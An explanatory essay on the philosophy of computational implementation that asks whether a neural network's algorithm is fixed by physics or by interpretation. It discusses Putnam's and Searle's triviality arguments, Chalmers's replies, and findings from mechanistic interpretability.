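# Is a neural network's computation fixed by its physical substrate or by interpretation?

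## What does it mean to say that a network computes something?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns some numbers into others through many small, similar steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes a result to later units. In a modern network, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Engineers therefore specify how the network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out what happens inside trained networks.

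Researchers often report that a neural network, or some part of it, "implements" an algorithm, meaning a definite step-by-step procedure. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s over what makes such a statement true of a physical thing. An algorithm is abstract, while a chip is a piece of silicon with voltages in it. The voltages and their causal relations may settle which algorithm the chip is running. Or the algorithm may depend partly on how someone interprets the voltages, so that another person could find a different algorithm in the same chip with equal justification.

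### One network at four levels

Psychologists have long used a task in which a child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match. The answer is "yes" if both pairs contain two of the same thing, or if both contain two different things, and "no" otherwise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an algorithm for this task and a tiny network that carries it out.

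The algorithm checks whether the first two objects are the same, then whether the last two are the same, and then whether those two results agree.

The network contains no instruction of that kind. It takes four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1 here, and sends them through two hidden layers of four units each to a single output. Every unit replaces a negative result with zero. The first layer calculates x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3. Its first two units are both zero exactly when x1 equals x2, and its last two are both zero exactly when x3 equals x4. If a is the sum of the first two units and b is the sum of the last two, the second layer calculates a − b, b − a, a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others. (If it added them instead, the network would give the wrong output whenever both pairs differ.) An output of zero counts as "yes"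 and anything above zero as "no".

On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, where the two numbers in each pair differ, the first layer takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second takes 0, 0, 1, 1. The output unit computes −1.98, which becomes zero, meaning "yes". On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first layer takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and the second takes 0, 1, 0, 1. The output is 0.01, meaning "no". A unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input.

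A computer stores each weight and activation as a string of bits. 0.99 has no exact finite form in binary, so the memory contains the nearest value that the number format allows. The memory is organized by address, not by layer, and the program that runs the network determines which address is used for which weight.

In a chip, the physical substrate, bits are represented by voltages. *Networking in the Physical World* (2008) describes getting from physical quantities to bits by measuring a quantity, turning the measurement into a digital symbol, and grouping the symbols into bit strings of the length the machine works with. Some of this is convention. Ma and Kanai discuss a single transistor in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). They argue that the label "1" is conventional, and engineers set the threshold above which a voltage counts as high. But whether that voltage then opens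 a gate or drives the next transistor depends on the device, regardless of what anyone calls the voltage.

One running network has four descriptions: voltages on a chip, stored numbers, weights and activations in layers, and a high-level algorithm. People use the word "implement" for more than one of the links between these descriptions, which causes confusion. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) notes that it can mean running an algorithm on a given architecture or realising that architecture in a physical material. Interpretability researchers usually mean the first, and chip designers the second.

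The network's list of matrices is already a complete procedure for getting from input to output, and *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) allows that one could call it an algorithm. An explanation at the top level adds a much shorter procedure that the long one carries out. This shorter procedure may not exist. *Mathematical Informatics* argues that one shouldn't expect a network with generic weights to have a succinct algorithm, so in some cases there may be no algorithm shorter than the network itself.

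### Mappings

An implementation mapping connects two levels. It is a rule that assigns physical states, or the states of a lower-level model, to the states of a formal computation. In the example, one mapping takes a range of voltages to the bit 1, another takes a string of bits to a number, and a third takes a pair of first-layer activations to "same" if they are equal and "different" otherwise. Applied in sequence, these mappings lead from the silicon to the three-step algorithm.

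The oldest account of implementation is the "simple mapping account." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists only two conditions for it. First, there must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation. Second, the physical transitions must mirror the formal ones, so if the computation goes from state s1 to s2, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to s1, it goes into one that maps to s2. A physical system usually has a continuum of states and a formal machine has discrete states, so in practice the mapping groups many physical states together, as engineers do when they count every voltage above a threshold as 1.

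Mappings also leave things out. The small network has thirteen variables and the algorithm has seven, and nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer. That seems harmless here, since Geiger and colleagues designed the weights to make the grouping obvious. Trained networks are harder to map. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that had learned the same task, researchers found no way to match groups of units directly to the algorithm's steps. They succeeded only after rotating the space of activations, so that a step corresponded to a direction across many units. Most people in the field would still consider this a fair way to read the network. It's harder to say what would make a mapping unfair, and much of the dispute over implementation is about which mappings to allow.

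### Four things that "what it computes" can mean

People who disagree about what a network computes are sometimes answering different questions.

In the weakest sense, what a network computes is its input-output function, which specifies the output for each input. For the small network, this is a table with sixteen rows. Asking whether the number of 1s among the inputs is even gives the same table, so a second algorithm could compute the function by keeping a running count, without ever comparing the members of a pair. The table doesn't show which of the two algorithms the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) identifies this gap as a common motive for looking inside networks, since a task usually has many possible solutions and success at it doesn't show which one a network has adopted.

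In a stronger sense, "what a network computes" means the algorithm it runs. The algorithm specifies the intermediate steps as well as the result for every input, including inputs the network never receives.

The formal states that the system passes through on a particular run are different again. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1 the algorithm passes through "different", "different", "yes". A slideshow with those three words on its slides does too, but nobody would say that it compares anything. Which computation a system performs therefore depends on the rule that governs its states as well as on the states themselves. Ma and Kanai grant the general point that a single trajectory leaves open which computation is going on, and they say that a real computing mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories.

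What the states represent depends on what the inputs stand for. The verdict on the second pair might mean "those two faces have the same expression" or "those two arrows point the same way", and the arithmetic is the same in either case. Even the input-output function depends on labels. If we read an output of zero as "no" instead of "yes", the same network tests whether the pairs fail to match. A forum post, *Pondering computation in the real world*, describes a home-built electrical circuit that adds two binary digits and shows the sum with a red and a green lamp. If the labels on the lamps are swapped, the circuit no longer adds, although nothing physical has changed. The post concludes that the computation can't be a function of the dynamics alone. One commenter replies that an adder read by its red lamp and an adder read by its green lamp do the same calculation, and that such labels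 were never the interesting part.

Both are partly right, because they are using "compute" in different senses. The labels determine whether the output means "two" or "one", but not how the circuit's states depend on one another. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is part of computation. Some hold that there is "no computation without representation", while others define computation by how a mechanism is organised and treat meaning as a separate question.

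### What interpretability researchers do

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Much of this work starts with features, which are properties of the input that some internal variable tracks and the network uses, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. Researchers also use "feature" to mean the internal variable itself. Williams and colleagues criticise this because what a network represents is a different question from which part of it does the representing. That part is often hard to identify because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for features in directions that run across many units.

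A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes circuits as small sets of components that together "implement a specific function", so the definition already contains the disputed word "implement".

Researchers look for features and circuits by observing a network or by intervening on it. Observing includes training a simple readout, called a probe, to recover some quantity from the activations. Intervening means changing an activation or blocking a connection while the network runs, and seeing what happens to the output. The two methods can support opposite conclusions, as Darade and Thorat (2026) found in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained three small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to report a single digit of a number N written in base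 B, with D giving the digit's position. The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by B. The models gave the correct answer on 99.83% of test cases, and linear probes recovered the quotient from the activations at D's position in the input with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. On their own, these results would suggest that the models use the textbook method.

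The interventions suggested otherwise. Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from the D position with what those positions would have read on another prompt. If the quotient were travelling along this route, a second prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the models switched to the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient could be recovered from that position, but the output used D. Probes could also recover much of the same information from the networks before any training, which is a good reason not to rely on probes alone. The test covers a single route through three small models and doesn't establish what algorithm they run. It does show that a network can have the right function, and contain the right quantities, without using those quantities where the textbook method would.

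Claims about larger models have the same form. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) makes a standard one when it says that the induction head, a component found in many language models, "implements a simple algorithm". When a token (a word or piece of a word) appears for the second time, the head copies whatever followed it the first time. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) goes further and concludes that three models all use the same procedure, the "Clock" algorithm, which represents each number as a point on a helix and combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. These claims sound as definite as a claim about which program a laptop is running. Whether they can be that definite depends on how tightly the facts about a network constrain the mapping.

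### Three theses

There are three kinds of answer. According to the uniqueness thesis, the physical facts determine exactly one computation. Interpretability researchers often write as though they accept this thesis, when they speak of a network's "true" features or of carving it at its joints. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition and see no good reason to make it. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

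According to the limited-family thesis, the physical facts rule out most computations but are compatible with several. Shagrir (2012) suggests in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that even theories of implementation designed to prevent everything from computing everything are consistent with a weaker version of that result.

According to the triviality thesis, the physical facts about a system rule out few or no computations, and the observer chooses which one it performs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle gave the best-known arguments for this thesis. They argued that almost any physical system implements almost any program, given enough freedom in how physical states are mapped to computational ones.

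The uniqueness thesis is distinct from the claim that computation is objective. Ma and Kanai defend the objectivity of implementation but accept that a system may have many levels of computational description, much as a heart is both a pump and an endocrine organ. Every member of a limited family of descriptions could be objectively true. By contrast, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) holds that a computational description only describes physical reality and never constitutes it, even when the description is grounded in a mechanism. Both works are chiefly about consciousness, but one can assess their claims about implementation without taking a view on consciousness.

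Testing the uniqueness thesis also requires specifying a level of description and a sense of "computes". The small network has an input-output function, a set of layer-by-layer sums and a three-step algorithm, but these describe it at different levels and should not count as rivals. Two algorithms are rivals if they fit the same weights equally well, as are two assignments of bits that fit the same voltages equally well. Whether the computation is unique may also depend on the level. Engineers chose the thresholds that map voltages to bits and built the device to respect them, and a published number format maps bits to weights. Nobody designed a mapping from a trained network's weights to an algorithm, so the researcher who proposes the algorithm usually has to propose the mapping as well.

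## Can any physical system be read as running any program?

The simple mapping account is appealing partly because it requires very little. *Computation in Context* (2024) points out that it relies only on the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map and works for many kinds of computational model. But the account does not limit which mapping rules count. A triviality argument uses that freedom to show that, on a given definition of implementation, almost every system implements almost every computation.

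These arguments were first aimed at theories of the mind. If having a mind only requires running the right program, and a rock runs every program, then a rock has a mind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) set out to block this conclusion. Shagrir adds that a human brain would be running infinitely many programs at once and so should have every possible mind. But the arguments don't depend on anything about minds, so they apply equally to a chip running a neural network.

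### A pail of water and a wall

Ian Hinckfuss imagined a transparent plastic pail of spring water standing in the sun. William Lycan published the example in 1981, and *Implementation and Interpretation* (Williams 2023) quotes his version. The water circulates as it warms, bacteria breed in it, and far more happens among its molecules. So much happens that some of it might by chance briefly match the steps of a human being's program, given suitable correlations between tiny physical events and the program's inputs, outputs and states.

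Hinckfuss says only "might", and he doesn't give the correlations or show that any exist. Mark Sprevak, whose doubts Williams reports, thinks the example describes only a possible, very unusual implementation. He thinks we'd need a reason to believe in an actual one before calling implementation trivial.

John Searle (2002) makes a stronger claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address first published in 1990. He says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as WordStar. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that a brain runs. Searle doesn't produce the pattern either, but asserts that such a large number of molecules must contain it.

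Searle cares more about the claim that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By syntax he means formal symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and the rules for changing them. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, so one could in principle build it from cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons. Searle concludes that a thing is a computer only relative to an observer who treats its states as symbols, whereas green leaves photosynthesise regardless of what anyone thinks.

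Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation would probably rule out the claim that a wall runs a program. The definition could require causal relations among the program's states, for instance, or a mechanism that people can program and control. But he doesn't think any such condition would make syntax intrinsic to the physical system. He argues that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role or interpretation that somebody assigns to it. He thinks this holds even if the 0s and 1s are only shorthand for discrete states and transitions between them.

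This is closer to a restatement than an argument. People do choose the labels, but Searle also needs to show that they choose how the labelled states depend on one another, and the carburettor example doesn't show that. Like a carburettor, a logic gate whose output voltage goes high only when both its input voltages are high produces a particular physical effect that a brick doesn't.

### Putnam's proof

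Hilary Putnam gave a method for finding the mapping, which the pail and wall examples lack. In 1967 he had proposed that a system performs whatever computation correctly describes it. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued against this view with a theorem that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a formal machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them.

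Chalmers quotes the central steps of Putnam's proof. The main proof covers automata without inputs or outputs, in which each state determines the next. The automaton in Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. A shorter example, with a rock from 12:00 to 12:04 and an automaton that runs A, B, A, B, is enough to show how the proof works.

1. Divide the period into four intervals of one minute, one for each step of the automaton.
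2. At every instant the rock has a maximal state, which is its complete physical condition down to the last detail. Collect all the maximal states it passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, and call the collection r1. Do the same for the other three minutes to get r2, r3 and r4.
3. Check that no maximal state belongs to two collections. Putnam argues that none can, because light and gravity from natural clocks keep reaching the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same condition.
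4. The automaton should be in A during the first and third minutes. Define a physical state a as "r1 or r3". It should be in B during the second and fourth, so define b as "r2 or r4".
5. Map a to A and b to B. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, and the automaton goes through A, B, A, B.

Definitions of this "either this or that" form are called disjunctions. The recipe doesn't depend on which automaton we start from. For a machine that cycles through three states, A, B, C and back to A, we define a as "r1 or r4", b as r2 and c as r3, and the same rock has run that machine in the same four minutes.

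| Time | Rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | r1 | A | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | r2 | B | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | r3 | A | C |
| 12:03–12:04 | r4 | B | A |

Putnam also wants to show that the rock's being in a causes it to move to b. For this he uses a second physical principle, that physical quantities vary continuously. He argues that someone with unlimited mathematical ability who knew that the rock was in a at some moment, and knew the conditions at its boundary, could work out the rock's maximal state. Given the boundary conditions at later moments and the laws of nature, they could then work out everything the rock does for the rest of the period.

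### What the proof assumes

The premise that the rock never repeats itself is probably the least important one, though it is the most visible. If the rock were in exactly the same condition at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that condition would have to count as both A and B, so no mapping would be consistent. Chalmers suspects that outside signals could sometimes cancel out and let a system repeat itself, but he accepts the premise because a theorem about every system that doesn't repeat itself would still be alarming.

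The proof also treats any disjunction as a legitimate physical state. The conditions in r1 and r3 don't need to have anything in common except that the rock was in them when the automaton was supposed to be in A. Chalmers doesn't think the argument can be blocked by requiring natural states, as many people want to do, because he knows of no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. He also corrects the common misreading that a and b change meaning over time. Each is a fixed collection of conditions, and Putnam uses times only to pick out those conditions.

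Then there is the assumption that only the actual run counts. If someone had carried the rock into the shade at 12:02, it would have gone into conditions that the mapping doesn't cover, and the mapping doesn't cover 12:05 in any case. Putnam's notion of causation is correspondingly weak. As Chalmers objects, his imaginary calculator gets to know what will arrive from outside during the next minute, which isn't part of the rock's present state. (Chalmers's own answer is to require that the transitions would also have held in circumstances that never arose.)

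The person who writes the mapping has to do the computation themselves. To decide whether r4 maps to A or B, you already need to know the automaton's fourth state. You could read a rock as finding the prime factors of a large number, but only after finding them yourself. A calculator's engineers, by contrast, fix the code for digits in advance, so users can learn the answer from the device.

That makes the rock useless as a computer, but it doesn't refute Putnam. Under the simple mapping account, a system can implement a program even if no one can use the mapping or find it before the run ends. So one has to either add a condition to the account or accept Putnam's result.

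### When the inputs and outputs are fixed

Putnam extended his theorem to automata with inputs and outputs. Requiring a system to take the right inputs and give the right outputs rules out a rock, but any system with the right input-output behaviour still realises every automaton that has that behaviour.

The construction hardly changes when the inputs and outputs have fixed meanings and only the internal states are free. If a system and an automaton would give the same outputs for the same inputs, we can pair each state the automaton would pass through in handling those inputs with the physical states the system was in at the corresponding times. Since the two agree on every output, the pairing never conflicts with anything observable. Putnam concluded that having a certain functional organisation would then amount to nothing more than behaving in a certain way.

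For example, the small network that judges whether two pairs match compares the members of each pair, but tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even would give the same answers. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the running count goes odd, odd, odd, even, and the final "even" means "yes". On 1, 1, 0, 1, it goes odd, even, even, odd, and the final "odd" means "no".

We can label the chip's complete stored contents p1 to p4 at four moments while it processes the first input, and q1 to q4 at four moments during the second. If we define "odd" as "p1, p2, p3, q1 or q4" and "even" as "p4, q2 or q3", then under this mapping the chip has kept a running count on both inputs, even though its weights compare pairs.

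We can assign labels this way for all sixteen inputs. The labels would conflict only if the chip had the same contents at two moments that need different labels. That can't happen if the chip keeps the input and a record of the current step in memory throughout.

This mapping is much better than the one for the rock. It covers every input the network could receive, and because it uses stored bits instead of exact physical conditions, it will also hold on later runs. The objection that it fits only one run therefore doesn't apply. Its weakness is that the labels could depend on the whole stored input. If someone changed an "odd" state in the chip to an "even" one halfway through, there would be no reason to expect the remaining steps to proceed as a count would from the new state.

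Williams separates two complaints that are often made together. One is that too many systems implement some computation, and the other is that a single system performs every computation. The second is the more serious problem for claims about neural networks. An interpretability researcher can accept the first, because a finding that a model adds numbers by a certain method still holds if a rock somewhere also counts as adding.

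A problem arises when the model also counts as using every other method of addition. Researchers who disagree about a network normally agree about its inputs and outputs, which they can check by running it. Their dispute is about the steps in between. If Putnam's second result holds, "this model adds with the Clock algorithm" means no more than "this model adds", and there would be no point in looking inside. A 2025 theorem gives a similar result directly for neural networks, using mappings defined on their activations.

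Fixing the inputs and outputs is itself a choice. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, recalls Searle's remark that a stomach also has inputs and outputs, which one could read as code for any number of symbolic processes. If we may decode inputs and outputs however we like, we are close to saying again that a rock runs any program. In practice, a network's users have already settled what its inputs and outputs are, and rival accounts of its internal algorithm assume that convention.

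### Are two readings already too many?

Schweizer defends the simple mapping account and thinks he can do so without a result as strong as Putnam's theorem. He argues only from the claim that a system has more than one computational reading, not that it has every one. For example, a device that computes "or" on 0s and 1s computes "and" if we swap the two labels throughout. In his view, once there are two interpretations, there is no objective fact about which computation the device is "actually" performing.

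He doesn't think that every interpretation is acceptable. He compares computers to tables. Whether an object meets the criteria for being a table may be objective, but people chose those criteria for their own purposes.

Schweizer is right that the uniqueness thesis fails if there are two equally good readings at the same level. But that doesn't mean an observer makes either reading true. The device's behaviour determines that it computes "or" under one labelling and "and" under the other, and that no such relabelling will make it compute "exclusive or". Putnam's construction is more damaging, because it removes the constraints on everything between input and output.

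### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Alexander Lerchner argues for a version of Searle's position that doesn't rely on counting possible mappings. He claims that symbolic computation is a description that depends on a "mapmaker". Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, but the views are his own (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

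Lerchner starts from the usual picture of computation, which consists of physical states, abstract states and a mapping between them. He argues that only the physical states are in the machine.

Lerchner's first premise is that physical quantities at the scale of chips and cells vary continuously and don't come with labels. He accepts as a physical fact that a circuit can settle into stable states, such as a transistor holding at 5 volts, and calls this discretization. But these states become symbols only when someone assigns them to a finite set such as {0, 1} and treats many slightly different voltages as the same symbol, which he calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts physically changes the chip but not the computation. He concludes that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules rather than the physics.

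Lerchner's other main premise is that the abstract states are concepts, and that a concept exists only in an agent that has formed it from experience. On this view, the mapping can't exist in the machine, because it connects a physical object to something in a mind.

Lerchner applies this argument to neural networks. The hardware stores their vectors as floating-point numbers, so even values that look continuous are symbols from a finite alphabet. The argument also applies to analog chips, because someone has to pick out a pattern of charge as a "readout" or a "hidden state". Lerchner infers from this dependence on a mapmaker that running an algorithm, however complex, cannot by itself produce consciousness.

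Some published replies support Lerchner. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts his argument in full and adds three conditions that a mapmaker has to meet. *From Maps to Metabolism* finds precedents for the argument in Searle and others. It also considers an objection from mechanistic accounts of computation, which treat computing as something that suitably organised mechanisms do. It answers that somebody still has to decide which states to distinguish, where the system ends and how to map it, and that the physical facts settle none of these. Critics object that Lerchner builds experience into his definition of a concept, and so he decides the matter in advance.

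The critics seem to have the stronger argument about computation. An abstract state can be defined as a position in a pattern of transitions, as people usually do with automata, and then it doesn't have to be in anyone's mind. In alphabetization, the mapmaker groups 2.0 and 2.1 volts together because the device already does. If both voltages are on the same side of the threshold, the next transistor in the circuit responds to them in much the same way. Ma and Kanai make this point about the transistor, and Lerchner's own discretization implies most of it.

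He also argues from a "melody paradox". A device steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. The sequence can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise, depending on the key used to decode it, and nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than another.

The four readings don't all show the same thing. Going from a melody to share prices changes what the states stand for but can leave the pattern of states unchanged. Playing the melody backwards isn't always possible with a fixed mapping from voltages to notes. Suppose the device holds one voltage for two steps and another for the third, and we read this as C, C, G. The reverse, G, C, C, needs different notes for the first two steps, but their voltage is the same. We could distinguish the two steps by some other physical difference, but that repeats Putnam's trick. The noise reading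 is the more serious case. Lerchner gets it by dividing the voltage range more finely or more coarsely, which changes the formal states themselves and raises the question of what makes one division better than another.

For a digital chip, the question has an answer at the level of bits, because the gates respond to some differences in voltage and ignore others. It may not have one at the level of a trained network's algorithm, but Lerchner's argument doesn't help decide such cases. One person might think the small network compares pairs, while another thinks it keeps a running count. Both accept the same floating-point format, so they share a mapmaker up to that point and still disagree about the algorithm.

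## Which conditions rule out the trivial readings?

Most philosophers who reject Putnam's conclusion keep the mapping and add a condition on which mappings count. A condition that rules out the rock doesn't always rule out the running-count reading of the small network, where someone relabels the contents of a chip that compares pairs so that it seems to keep an odd-or-even tally. The running-count reading is more worrying for neural networks, so it is a good test of each condition.

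### States and inputs that never came up

Under the simple mapping account, "if the rock is in a, it goes into b" only has to be true on the occasions when the rock was in a. Chalmers also requires counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened) to be true. However the system came to be in a, it would have to go into b. The same must hold for every transition in the automaton's rules, including those from states the system never entered and those on inputs it never received.

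Putnam's rock fails in two ways. If it had spent time in the shade, it would not have gone through the same sequence of states. And if the automaton has a state C that should lead to a state D, but the run reaches neither, Putnam's method doesn't specify which conditions of the rock count as C, let alone ensure that they lead to D.

Putnam objected that counterfactuals depend on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, and that this similarity is vaguer than the notion we want to explain. Chalmers answers that his condition requires only a lawful connection, one that holds in all or most circumstances, as gravity does, and involves no comparison of worlds.

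Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives another argument against the condition. He borrows Turing's example of a wheel with three positions that advances once a second unless a brake is on. If we know that the brake stays off, the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, just as a wheel with no brake would. Bishop then imagines a robot that looks at a red square throughout and whose program supposedly gives it conscious experience. If we delete, one at a time, the branches of the program that it never uses on this input, the robot ends up running through a fixed sequence of states, and Putnam's method can find that sequence in a rock. Bishop thinks it absurd that deleting an unused branch could diminish the robot's experience, so he concludes that counterfactuals can't matter to experience.

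This may be a serious problem for some theories of consciousness, but it's a weak objection to the condition on implementation, because deleting a program's unused branches produces a different program, even if both behave alike today. Bishop adds that a broken link between the robot's camera and its image memory would make the original robot as insensitive to its surroundings as the clockwork version. But the original program would still react to changes in the image memory, and the clockwork version wouldn't. Chalmers makes a similar point about people whose senses don't work, saying that their inputs are signals further in than the sense organs.

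Another objection is that the condition excludes the original case of computing, a person with pencil and paper. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Schweizer (2019) works through a small Turing machine by hand. The machine adds a third 1 to a row of two, and he writes out the tape at each of its six steps. He says that no line on the page causes the next, and that we accept the sequence as an implementation because it follows the rules, without needing to know what went on in his brain.

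The obvious reply is that Schweizer is part of the mechanism. If the row had had three 1s, he would have written something else, and the condition requires only that kind of dependence, however indirect the causal route. A photocopy of his page contains the same lines, but it only records the computation and doesn't perform it, because changing one line doesn't change the next.

### A clock and a dial

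Chalmers then found that his own condition is easy to meet for simple automata. Suppose a rock contains a clock, which is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, which is a part with many possible settings that stays at whichever one it is set to. Radioactive decay might supply the clock, and marks on the surface could serve as the dial. Chalmers proved that any system with both implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs.

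Suppose an automaton goes from A to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. The rock's dial is at 1, and its clock runs from 1 to 4. We label the combinations of dial and clock as follows.

| Dial setting | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual run) | A | B | A | B |
| 2 (never used) | C | D | A | B |

The states C and D, which the run never reaches, now have physical counterparts. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone through C, D, A, B, as the rules require. In whichever labelled combination we find the rock, the clock moves on, the dial stays put, and the next label is correct. (The last column has no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states.)

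He attributed this to a fault in the automata. Without inputs, an automaton's states form a few unbranching sequences that end in loops, and a clock and a dial can reproduce those sequences. So he added inputs, which let one state lead to different successors.

That wasn't enough either, because a system with a dial and a record of every input so far implements every finite-state automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers compares a device that outputs zero whatever it receives with one that tests whether its input is a prime number and then outputs zero either way. If the first device has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the prime-tester under the definition.

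The running-count reading gets through the same gap, because the chip keeps its four inputs in memory.

### A separate part for each component

Chalmers traced the problem to the automaton's states, which are single labels with no internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, and each component has a rule that gives its next value from the current components and inputs. A physical system implements this kind of automaton only if it has a separate region for each component and every combination of values would lead to the right transition, including combinations that never occur.

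Keeping a record of inputs no longer helps. Suppose an automaton has three components and each region of the system keeps its own record. If we change the contents of the second region, the first will carry on as before, but the automaton's rules will usually require it to behave differently.

One could repair this by making every region record the contents of all three regions at every step. Each record would triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original length. Chalmers still doesn't want to count such a system as an implementation. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each formal transition, or counting only causally relevant parts, but he leaves the details open.

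The size argument is stronger for larger computations. With n components, the false implementation has to grow n-fold at every step, so one for a network with thousands of activations in each of dozens of layers would be too large to build. The small network has only thirteen variables and finishes in three steps. Thirteen cubed is 2,197, so someone could in principle build a false implementation of it. An ordinary chip isn't one, because it doesn't accumulate copies of its earlier states.

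The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. Chalmers mentions virtual memory, where a value's location changes depending on what space is free. Programs that run neural networks also reuse memory, so the first and second layers may occupy the same cells at different times. But Chalmers can't simply drop the requirement, because if any grouping of whole-system states could count as a component, then anything that implemented the corresponding automaton with undivided states would also implement the one with components.

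One of Chalmers's proposed solutions is to show first that the chip implements a more detailed automaton, whose components are fixed memory cells, and then to derive the network's variables from it mathematically by following pointers. This seems right for memory addresses, but it leaves a second mapping to justify, and Chalmers doesn't say in general which mappings of this kind we should allow.

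### Natural states

Another option is to restrict which physical states count. Jack Copeland, Matthias Scheutz and Peter Godfrey-Smith all require that a formal state correspond to a natural physical state, not an arbitrary grouping of states. Godfrey-Smith addresses the issue in *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009), which extends the arguments of Hinckfuss, Putnam, Searle and others.

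The condition excludes disjunctions such as "r1 or r3", along with the clock-and-dial labels. It also seems to exclude the running count, because "odd" there is just a list of memory contents.

According to Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Chalmers doubted this approach in 1996 but later found it somewhat attractive. Asking how the rest of the device responds also makes the condition less mysterious. The next gate's threshold gives us a reason to group voltages that doesn't depend on the computation we hope to find. By contrast, no part of the rock responds alike to r1 and r3. Naturalness in this sense comes in degrees, so there will be borderline cases.

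### Mappings that do the computing themselves

In *What Is Computation?* (1996), Copeland calls a model "honest" only if nobody assigns its labels after the fact and the relevant counterfactuals are true. He would therefore reject a mapping whose author has to do the computation first.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson proposes a test for claims such as that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable way of encoding positions into the water and reading moves out of it. The test compares a chess program that consults the waterfall with the best program that doesn't. If the waterfall saves no time or memory, the encoding and decoding did all the computation. Aaronson conjectures that the waterfall would save neither. The test doesn't require us to decide which physical states are natural.

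It works much less well for easy tasks. Anyone can tell whether two pairs match about as quickly without a chip as with one, so the test can't show that the small network does the work even on the engineers' reading. Nor is the running-count mapping expensive. Sixteen inputs and four moments make a table of sixty-four labels, and a simple rule generates all of them from the stored input. What's wrong with the running count is that nothing in the chip uses it, which a limit on the difficulty of the mapping doesn't capture. (Simplicity limits come up again for alignment maps, where the objects to be matched are far larger.)

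### Mechanisms with a function

Gualtiero Piccinini starts from mechanisms, which are parts organised so that their activities together produce some phenomenon. Maley (2023) sets out the 2015 version of Piccinini's account in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. On this account, a physical computing system is a mechanism that has a purpose, as a heart has the purpose of pumping blood. At least one of its purposes must be to process physical variables according to a rule that maps inputs, and perhaps internal states, to outputs. The processing must also be medium-independent, meaning that the rule depends only on differences along certain physical dimensions, such as voltage. The account doesn't require the variables to represent anything.

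The rock fails because it does not have the purpose of turning a into b. A calculator passes because its purpose is to calculate and its circuits respond to voltage levels rather than to their own mass or colour.

Maley objects that Piccinini's account counts either too much or too little as computation. Piccinini's notion of a rule is so broad that a lawn sprinkler follows one, since the incoming water pressure and the nozzle position determine the pressure and speed of the water coming out. The requirement of medium independence therefore has to exclude many rule-following systems. Maley argues that if medium independence only means that a rule ignores some physical properties, far too many things compute. If it means that the rule applies to abstract digits, we need a further mapping from, say, "4.5 to 5.5 volts" to "1". Engineers provide this mapping for a calculator, but nobody provides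 it for a brain, so we would have to assume that the brain computes before we could apply the account to it.

Chips avoid this dilemma because they have designers. A trained network's algorithm is in much the same position as the brain's. Training favours weights that give good outputs, so it's reasonable to say that the network has the function of producing them. It's much less clear that its function includes producing them by any particular series of steps.

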